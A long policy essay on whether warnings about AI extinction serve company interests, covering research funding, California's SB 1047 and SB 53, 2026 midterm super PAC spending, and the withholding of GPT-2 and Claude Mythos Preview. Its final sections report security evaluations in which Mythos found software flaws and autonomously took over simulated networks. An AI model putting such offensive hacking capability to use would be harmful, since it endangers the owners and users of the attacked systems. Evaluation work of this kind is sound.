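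The reviewers found that hardly any paper discussed the last point, although any forecast of a runaway AI has to assume chips, data centres, investors and a political climate that lets the work continue. Most papers treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply grow. The reviewers connect this to the authors' training. Computer scientists, engineers and some analytic philosophers dominate the literature, and few papers draw on the social sciences or the rest of the humanities. One of the few exceptions compares an uncontrollable AI to a market economy that already pursues returns on capital regardless of the effect on people.

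The review makes a more precise point about status than Calo does. Many papers assign numbers to the danger. One, for instance, puts the chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years at 5 per cent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures look objective and so turn an author into an expert who can tell governments what to do. The figures do have this effect, but they also let readers compare a forecast with what happens, which vague alarm does not.

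The search method may partly explain the missing disciplines. The search terms are the vocabulary of people who study extinction, and the reviewers kept only papers that were mainly about it. A sociologist writing about the power of AI companies would probably use other words, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics seem to publish outside these databases. The review does support the narrower conclusion that a minister who relies on the indexed literature about existential risk will learn little about who owns AI systems.

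The reviewers' account of politics is less reliable. They write that ties between Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Vance's speech in Paris suggests otherwise, and Andreessen is among the best-known opponents of slowing AI down. The reviewers also call the risks "wishful worries" that policymakers need not prioritise, but the danger could be real even if the literature on it neglects chips and investors.

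### Money on every side

The donors' defenders often reply that industry spends far more on lobbying. Transformer reports the companies' disclosed lobbying totals for 2025, which readers can compare with the income listed in Horizon's tax filings.

| Organisation | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying on every subject |
| Google | $16.5 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying on every subject |
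| OpenAI and Anthropic together | $6 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying on every subject |
| Horizon | about $10 million a year, 2022 to 2024 | Grants received for all its work, including biotechnology |

The reply is right about Meta and Google, although much of their lobbying has nothing to do with AI. It is wrong about the two companies that critics most often connect with extinction warnings, because Horizon alone took in more each year than the two combined spent on lobbying. But these sums measure different activities, since lobbyists ask for votes while fellows report to senators. The company figures also leave out election spending and gifts to think tanks. Some critics overstate donor spending on AI. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan attack from the right, credits Coefficient Giving with $3.9 billion in grants, but that total covers all its causes.

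TechCongress, a fellowship with no special interest in extinction, is a fairer comparison for Horizon. It has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One of them helped write an antitrust report on digital markets, a subject close to the critics' concerns. About two-thirds of TechCongress fellows move on to public service or non-profits. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which makes the case for donating to Horizon, reports that 100 per cent of Horizon's former fellows stayed in policy or public service. If that is accurate, the donors' most lasting effect will come from the fellows' careers rather than from any particular bill. Horizon is still recruiting, and a Rutgers careers notice invited applications for jobs starting in 2027.

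Critics of extinction warnings have funders too. The Ford Foundation's grants to DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League are small beside Georgetown's $97 million, but they also pay for the time of people with a point of view. European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* describes paying a legal academic to prepare public-interest groups for negotiations over Europe's digital rules, and helping organisations to oppose facial surveillance at Hungary's Pride marches. The German research ministry paid for the Karlsruhe review. Nobody should dismiss this work, or RAND's, because of who funded it.

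Congress could rely less on outside advisers if it had its own source of technical advice, like the Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in the 1990s. The office produced about 750 reports over 23 years under a board with equal numbers from each party. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that runs an AI fellowship, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

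## The California safety bills and the election money

If AI companies warn of extinction to get rules that hurt their competitors, they should support such rules when a legislature considers them. Two California bills tested this prediction. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first, SB 1047, to address catastrophic risks from AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's milder replacement, SB 53.

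### What the bills required

Both bills dealt with frontier developers and rare disasters, not with everyday harms such as biased hiring. The amended text of the first bill, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered harms such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a detailed testing plan. Companies renting out very large amounts of computing power would have had to identify their customers, and a new state board would have approved the audit rules.

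SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the state does not decide how strict the plan should be. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of the risks they found. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

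| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Companies with full duties | Any developer of such a model | Only those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
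| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the highest fine under SB 1047 would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. Under SB 53 it is $1 million. But SB 1047's fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, while a company can violate SB 53 by failing to publish a document.

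### Who supported them

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous" and listed the political arm of the Center for AI Safety among the bill's three sponsors. Fortune (2024) noted that Open Philanthropy funded the center and that the center's head, Dan Hendrycks, advised Elon Musk's xAI. The bill therefore had support from the donors and campaigners whom critics accuse of working for the leading AI companies, although those companies mostly opposed it.

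| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse it; said after it passed that it could "live with it" |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Not registered |
| Meta | Objected that it would deter innovation | Not registered |
| Anthropic | Refused support at first, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported |
| Elon Musk | Supported | Not registered |
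| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Not registered |
| Y Combinator | Opposed | Not registered |
| Academics | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for; Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun against | University of California and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI for |
| Unions | The actors' union SAG-AFTRA for | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and an ironworkers' council for |

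"Not registered" means the name is missing from the list of supporters and opponents that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published two days before the session ended. A company could still oppose the bill through a trade association.

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* points out that no large technology company publicly supported SB 1047, although opponents described it as a way for market leaders to keep out competitors. Musk was the only owner of a frontier developer to support it. His support is weak evidence of a commercial plan, because his company would have had to comply and he had been warning about AI for a decade.

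The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that more than 130 start-up founders joined Y Combinator, an investor in very young companies, in objecting to the bill's vague wording. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a longer argument, saying that big software companies have plenty of lawyers for compliance, while start-ups would have to pay expensive outside ones. It also said that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models (existing models that someone has trained further). That was true of the version it discussed, but legislators later added a $10 million minimum.

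The firm was less careful with its evidence that the bill would soon apply to start-ups. It counted three models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to the fine-tuning of a model that was already covered, not to a model's whole training run. It also noted that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but the bill's threshold applied to the cost of a single model. The firm disclosed that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers.

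OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the dangers concerned national security. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, suggested that the states could legislate on biased hiring and deepfakes instead. OpenAI was steering legislators away from catastrophes and towards present harms, the reverse of what critics usually accuse AI companies of doing. In Brussels two years earlier, it had asked for lighter duties on ordinary uses such as hiring. In both places the company resisted the rules legislators were about to pass, whichever kind of harm they dealt with. In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a supporter of the bill asked whether OpenAI would back the same text as a federal law, since if it would not, state regulation was not its real objection.

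Opponents of SB 53 made the request that capture theory would predict. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, objected to the revenue threshold. They said the law should depend on how risky a model is, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can also build a powerful one. The argument has merit, and an expert group appointed by Newsom had also made it. But without the threshold, small developers would have faced the same compliance costs as Google, which is how a licence can help a large firm. Anthropic, the company most often accused of seeking capture, instead praised the exemption for smaller companies in its letter supporting the bill.

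Other supporters of SB 53 also had something to gain. The law sets up a 14-member group to plan a public computing centre for AI research, reserves three seats for labour organisations, and calls for the group to place the centre at the University of California if possible. These rewards are small, and the unions and the university may well have supported the bill without them.

### Newsom's reasons

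Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he objected to the bill's design. He thought that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He complained that the bill did not consider whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments", and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI's abilities were developing.

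Newsom then appointed the group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Yet most of the objections in the veto message also apply to SB 53. It uses the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill, exempts more companies from its main duties, and has rules that depend no more on where a system is used. The two bills differ most in how much they require of developers. Newsom begins his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so their opposition probably mattered more than he acknowledged.

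He also wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on known AI risks in the previous 30 days, which is further evidence against the distraction hypothesis.

### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

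Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, would prefer one federal standard, and had supported SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared transparency rules to labels on food and medicine, and said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry.

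Sacks was wrong about the frenzy if he meant laws inspired by fear of catastrophe. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills that year. Only about a dozen were safety bills like SB 53, while 320 dealt with deepfakes and 33 were broad consumer-protection bills. Anthropic can hardly have been responsible for most of these bills. The figures also weaken the distraction hypothesis, because state legislators introduced far more bills on present harms than on catastrophes. SB 53 itself puts very little burden on start-ups, which will rarely train a model above the computing threshold and have only light duties if they do.

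The accusation of capture has more behind it. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee that it would not support SB 1047 without major changes. Several of the changes it wanted are in SB 53:

- developers have 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours;
- no new state agency oversees frontier models;
- each company decides what goes into its own safety plan;
- the whistleblower rules cover employees but not contractors.

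Others wanted a lighter law too, so the match does not show that Anthropic wrote it. Anthropic had also asked for a rule that could have been very expensive for it. Under that rule, a company would share liability if its poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, even when someone else had misused the model. Anthropic called this the core of its proposal, but SB 53 does not include it. A company that wanted only cheap rules would have had no reason to suggest this one.

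In August 2024, after Wiener had accepted many of its amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that SB 1047 presented "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", but did not ask him to sign it. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, and its letter to the Assembly argued that without the law, developers might cut back their safety work to compete. Anthropic already published a safety plan, so the law cost it little and prevented competitors from saving money by dropping theirs. This is a mild form of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic's advantage was small, because its rivals were large companies and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar plans, and someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe would have wanted the same rule.

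### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Both sides then spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| Group | Main backers | Spent | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|
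| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other safety donors | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national policy on AI. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave most of its money to candidates who were already likely to win. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, reports that the group lost most of the competitive races it entered. Its largest failure was in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state, where it spent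 more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race.

The most expensive contest between the two groups was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier developers, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. The victory cost Leading the Future money from two donors. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million, though he had already given the same amount earlier in the year. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

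Public First's winners included Wiener, who will enter Congress in January, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Public First also lost seven races, and neither group's record shows how many votes its advertisements changed. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. That view probably did more than either group's money to help candidates who favoured regulation.

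Spending on a candidate did not guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state regulation of AI. But blocking a law is easier than passing one. Jesse Hunt, the group's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A few senators who are grateful for campaign support can stop a bill or demand concessions, even when most voters want the bill to pass.

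### What companies gain by dismissing the alarm

A company can expect lighter rules if it persuades legislators that AI is an ordinary technology. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, developers avoided annual audits and fines that would have risen with the cost of their models.

Makers of AI chips have another interest in AI being seen as safe, because governments restrict the sale of goods they consider dangerous. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading supplier, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. He later spent months lobbying the Trump administration, which agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped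 by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments, so the approvals have not yet brought it much revenue. American export controls have more to do with China's armed forces than with human extinction, but Huang would find it harder to argue for these sales if he agreed that advanced AI might kill everyone.

Companies that release open-weight models want to avoid responsibility for what other people do with them. Meta, IBM and many start-ups belong to the AI Alliance, which argued that SB 1047 would punish developers for changes they could not control. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* also quotes Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who feared that the bill would concentrate AI in a few large companies. The article reports that Google and IBM help fund her institute. The Alliance's objection was partly right. The amended bill did not require developers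 to be able to shut down copies outside their control, but they still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause a catastrophe, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning.

The biggest gain at stake is federal preemption, a national law that would override state laws. A company that sells across the country would reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty, but if Congress cancelled the state laws and put little in their place, developers would also escape duties such as those in SB 53. In 2025 Republicans tried to include limits on state regulation of AI in a large budget bill. Amodei called the proposal "too blunt", and Congress passed the bill without it. Leading the Future has since supported candidates who oppose what it calls a patchwork of state rules. They include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-wrote a federal bill on frontier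 models. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* lists him among the candidates the group helped in the June primaries.

None of this shows that Andreessen, Huang or LeCun is insincere. They may think the danger is imaginary and have invested accordingly, but their reassurances deserve the same skepticism as Amodei's warnings.

### Weakening a law, or supporting a mild one

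The theory that leading companies want safety laws to crush start-ups fits poorly with what happened in California. Most of the leading companies opposed the stricter bill, and both bills spared small developers. Industry could still have shaped the law to its advantage in other ways.

Industry can influence regulation by weakening a bill that will probably pass. To satisfy opponents of SB 53, legislators removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the highest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and let companies keep assessments of models they use internally out of public view. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which helped medium-sized developers but not the largest ones. The trade associations kept opposing the bill or asking for more changes. American policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared something close to this,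 and it did not depend on anyone exaggerating the danger.

A company can also support a mild law to avoid a strict one. Suppose a mild law would cost a developer $2 million a year and a strict one $50 million. If the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of the strict law passing when no law is in place, its expected cost is $5 million a year. If passing the mild law cut that chance to 4 per cent, the expected cost would fall to about $3.9 million. The developer would gain from supporting the mild law as long as it cut the chance of the strict one to about 6 per cent or less.

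New York offers some evidence that a mild state law can make stricter rules less likely. In 2025 its legislature passed Bores's bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after securing changes that cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and said the law built on California's framework. SB 53 also makes stricter local rules less likely, because it prevents California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

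The argument that AI developers support mild laws to prevent stricter ones explains OpenAI's behaviour at least as well as Anthropic's. A developer that expects others to get a mild law passed can stay quiet, still be protected from stricter laws, and say afterwards that it finds the law acceptable. But Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, which helped send Wiener and other supporters of stricter regulation to Congress. If Anthropic had supported SB 53 to prevent stricter laws, it would have had little reason to pay to elect people who want to write them. But it may still expect to influence what they write, and it may be better prepared than its competitors to comply.

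## Models called too dangerous to release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

A company that refuses to sell a finished product can lose money from the first day, while one that supports a safety bill loses nothing unless the bill passes, so the refusal looks like better evidence of real fear. OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI was worried about automated fake text and Anthropic about cyberattacks, rather than extinction. But critics cite both decisions as examples of selling AI through fear, and outsiders can check both warnings.

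### GPT-2 in four instalments

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word by training on the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue for several paragraphs. A former OpenAI intern, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), was shocked by how well it told a story about English-speaking unicorns. In 2016, the same writer had struggled to get one plausible sentence out of an earlier kind of system.

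OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would publish only a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withhold the full model, its training data and its training code. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse, and produce spam and phishing messages. It had not seen anyone do these things with GPT-2. Its evidence was a set of hand-picked samples and a version of the model that could write Amazon reviews on request.

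OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement was more modest than its reputation and did not use the phrase "too dangerous". OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, were among the authors. Ryan Calo, who later criticised the extinction statement, commented on a draft.

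The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of news coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", and argues that OpenAI should have published everything. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that most researchers had reacted badly, and that some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. He did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, but made the case for release because he thought it had received little careful attention. The digital-rights group EFF also left that question open, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

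OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* responded to people who compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, another tool for making fakes. It argued that fake media had never been easier to produce and that people relied on social media for the truth more than ever.

OpenAI then released the model in stages over nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version released (parameters) | What OpenAI reported |
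|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Possible misuses, but no cases |
| May | 355 million | Outside partners were testing the larger versions |
| August | 774 million | 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The August result is less alarming than it sounds because a person had chosen some of the GPT-2 articles from a larger batch, as a propagandist might. In November, OpenAI reported that readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the version already released. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause, so the model could do some of what OpenAI feared.

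*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. The company found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but nobody writing the code. The people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI believed that media coverage of its first announcement, which had warned of misuse, had prompted the discussion. It had declined by mid-May.

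This search had obvious gaps. OpenAI could not see what intelligence agencies or well-organised criminals were doing in private, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It was also checking its own prediction, although its finding of no misuse did not support that prediction.

The delay might have prevented some misuse, but others soon built similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the original. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later a signatory of the pause letter, decided not to publish his copy. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. Much stronger models later did make convincing fake text cheap to produce, so OpenAI was right about where the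 technology was heading but wrong, or at least far too early, about the danger of GPT-2.

The episode did little to draw attention away from present harms. Spam and disinformation were already problems in 2019, and OpenAI also used the delay to study gender, racial and religious bias in GPT-2. It published the results in a format that Margaret Mitchell, later one of the sharpest critics of the pause letter, had helped devise.

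### Mythos and its chosen users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made the more specific claim that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos had combined several flaws to take complete control of a machine.

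Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use Mythos to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they put in and $125 for every million the model produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source groups.

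Anthropic has since widened access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, many of them in power, water and health care. In October the company opened three tiers of access to security professionals who pass its checks. It still kept later Mythos models for vetted users, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

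Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compared the Claude Mythos announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times. OpenAI had held that model back, she wrote, then released it, "and nothing happened" except that people became more curious about the company. She noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But she called Anthropic's evidence unsettling, and said that without access to the model it was hard to judge how far the company was exaggerating.

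Sam Altman was blunter, comparing Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell a $100 million shelter to customers of its own choosing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He said "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify leaving AI in the hands of a few people who consider themselves trustworthy, though he granted that some of the safety concerns were real. The comparison was wrong about the money, at least at first, because Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of use. Altman was also a competitor with a long record of similar warnings. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*.

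A week before Altman's remark, OpenAI had itself offered a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). On 7 May the company restricted the model's successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure.

The two companies' policies differed slightly. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the restricted model was mainly a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests, and anyone could use the ordinary version. OpenAI also wanted to admit thousands of individuals through identity checks, and thought it wrong for a company to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Anthropic withheld its model from the public entirely and picked the first users itself. Altman therefore had a real disagreement with Anthropic about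 access, but he could hardly object to the idea that some AI security tools are unsafe to sell to everyone.

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, judged this warning more real than the company's earlier ones.

### What withholding has to cost

Economists have a standard test for whether an action is evidence of what someone knows. In 1973 Michael Spence explained why employers might value a degree even if students learned nothing useful. A degree can separate capable people from others if capable people find it easier to earn, but not if everyone finds it equally easy. More generally, a signal is credible only if people who lack the quality it indicates would not gain by faking it.

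Suppose two companies say their new models are too dangerous to sell, and one of them is bluffing. Either could make $500 million from general sales. The honest company expects misuse to cost it $600 million in lawsuits and lost customers, while the bluffer expects it to cost only $50 million. If they withhold their models, each gets publicity worth $100 million and might also sell access to a few large customers, who are unlikely to misuse it, for $400 million.

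| Choice | Honest company | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone | Loses $100 million | Gains $450 million |
| Withhold from everyone | Gains $100 million | Gains $100 million |
| Withhold from the public, sell to large customers | Gains $500 million | Gains $500 million |

If the companies cannot sell a withheld model to anyone, only the honest one withholds its model, so the public can learn something from its decision. Once they can sell it to large customers, the bluffer also does better by withholding, and the public can no longer learn anything from the decision. The honest company then needs some other way to prove that its model is dangerous.

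By this standard, OpenAI's 2019 decision was a weak signal. OpenAI had no commercial product and would have given GPT-2 away, so it lost no sales. It lost goodwill among researchers but gained a lot of attention, and it ended the announcement by inviting people excited about language models to apply for jobs.

Anthropic did give up sales by withholding Mythos, a finished model that was better than anything it was selling. Many programmers would have paid for it, since its skill at security came from its general skill at writing and understanding code. But the loss was smaller than the model's full sales would have been, because customers who could not have Mythos could buy Anthropic's other models instead. A shortage of computing capacity would have reduced the loss further, because a company gives up little by turning away customers it cannot serve. The evidence for such a shortage is thin.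 A machine-written summary, *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts*, attributes a report of one to the *Financial Times*.

Selective access therefore had both costs and benefits for Anthropic. The free use resembled a trial offer to some of the world's largest software buyers, and cost Anthropic only what it spent on running the model. Participants would later pay several times the price of the company's best public model. While the public waited for Mythos, Anthropic also launched Claude Security, a tool for business customers that uses its public models to find and fix software flaws. But a company that cared only about revenue could have sold Mythos to these customers and everyone else.

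The chosen companies also benefited. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell cybersecurity, and getting a powerful new tool before most of their competitors gave them a reason to speak well of Anthropic. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an academic survey, pointed out that outside testers may fear losing early access to a model if they publish unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral board decide who gets access. Anthropic chose its partners itself, so their praise should carry somewhat less weight.

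Anthropic benefited in so many ways from withholding Mythos that its decision is weak evidence that the model was dangerous. The evidence for the warning has to come from people outside the company.

### What outsiders found

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos soon after the announcement. Some of its tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed an average of 22 steps across all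 ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version took over the first network in six of ten attempts, and a second network, which no earlier model had taken over, in three of ten.

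*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about 15 such tests into a single index. The index mostly measures how well models write exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, rather than how well they find flaws. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a margin of error from three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people saw no difference between the two models. Epoch AI attributes this to some early comparisons that used a weaker version of Mythos than the one Anthropic gave its partners, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

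The evidence that Mythos was much better at *finding* flaws is weaker. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, showed small, cheap models the code containing some of Anthropic's best examples. All eight recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery, and one worked out most of the 27-year-old OpenBSD problem. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that a good search system, the kind of product AISLE sells, matters more than an expensive model.

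Fort's test was much easier than the original task because he had already picked out the faulty lines, so the models did not have to search an operating system for them. He says he was not testing whether small models could do the whole job. Prompted by a reader, he also showed the models a corrected version of the FreeBSD code, and most of them still reported a flaw in at least one of three attempts. A tool like that would give programmers too many false alarms. None of the models came up with the method Mythos had used to deliver its attack in 15 separate pieces.

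In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport cites the security researcher Philo Groves, who noted that Mythos's attack on the Firefox browser worked only with some normal protections switched off and built on flaws an earlier Claude model had found. This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic presented that example, but the flaws in Firefox were real. Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed 271 of them in a single release while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier.

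Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May has the most useful figures on accuracy. By then the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Most of the partners' findings were still secret, to give people time to install the fixes. Anthropic gave a fuller account of its own search through more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Flaws in open-source software rated high or critical | Number by 22 May 2026 |
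|---|---|
| Found, by Mythos's own rating | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and as serious as claimed | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Six outside security firms did nearly all the checking. They found that about nine in ten of the flaws they checked were real, but that Mythos had overrated the severity of many, and only 62 per cent deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic's claim of thousands of serious flaws was therefore an estimate when the company made it, though a reasonable one. If the rest of the 6,202 flaws matched the sample, about 3,900 of them would be serious.

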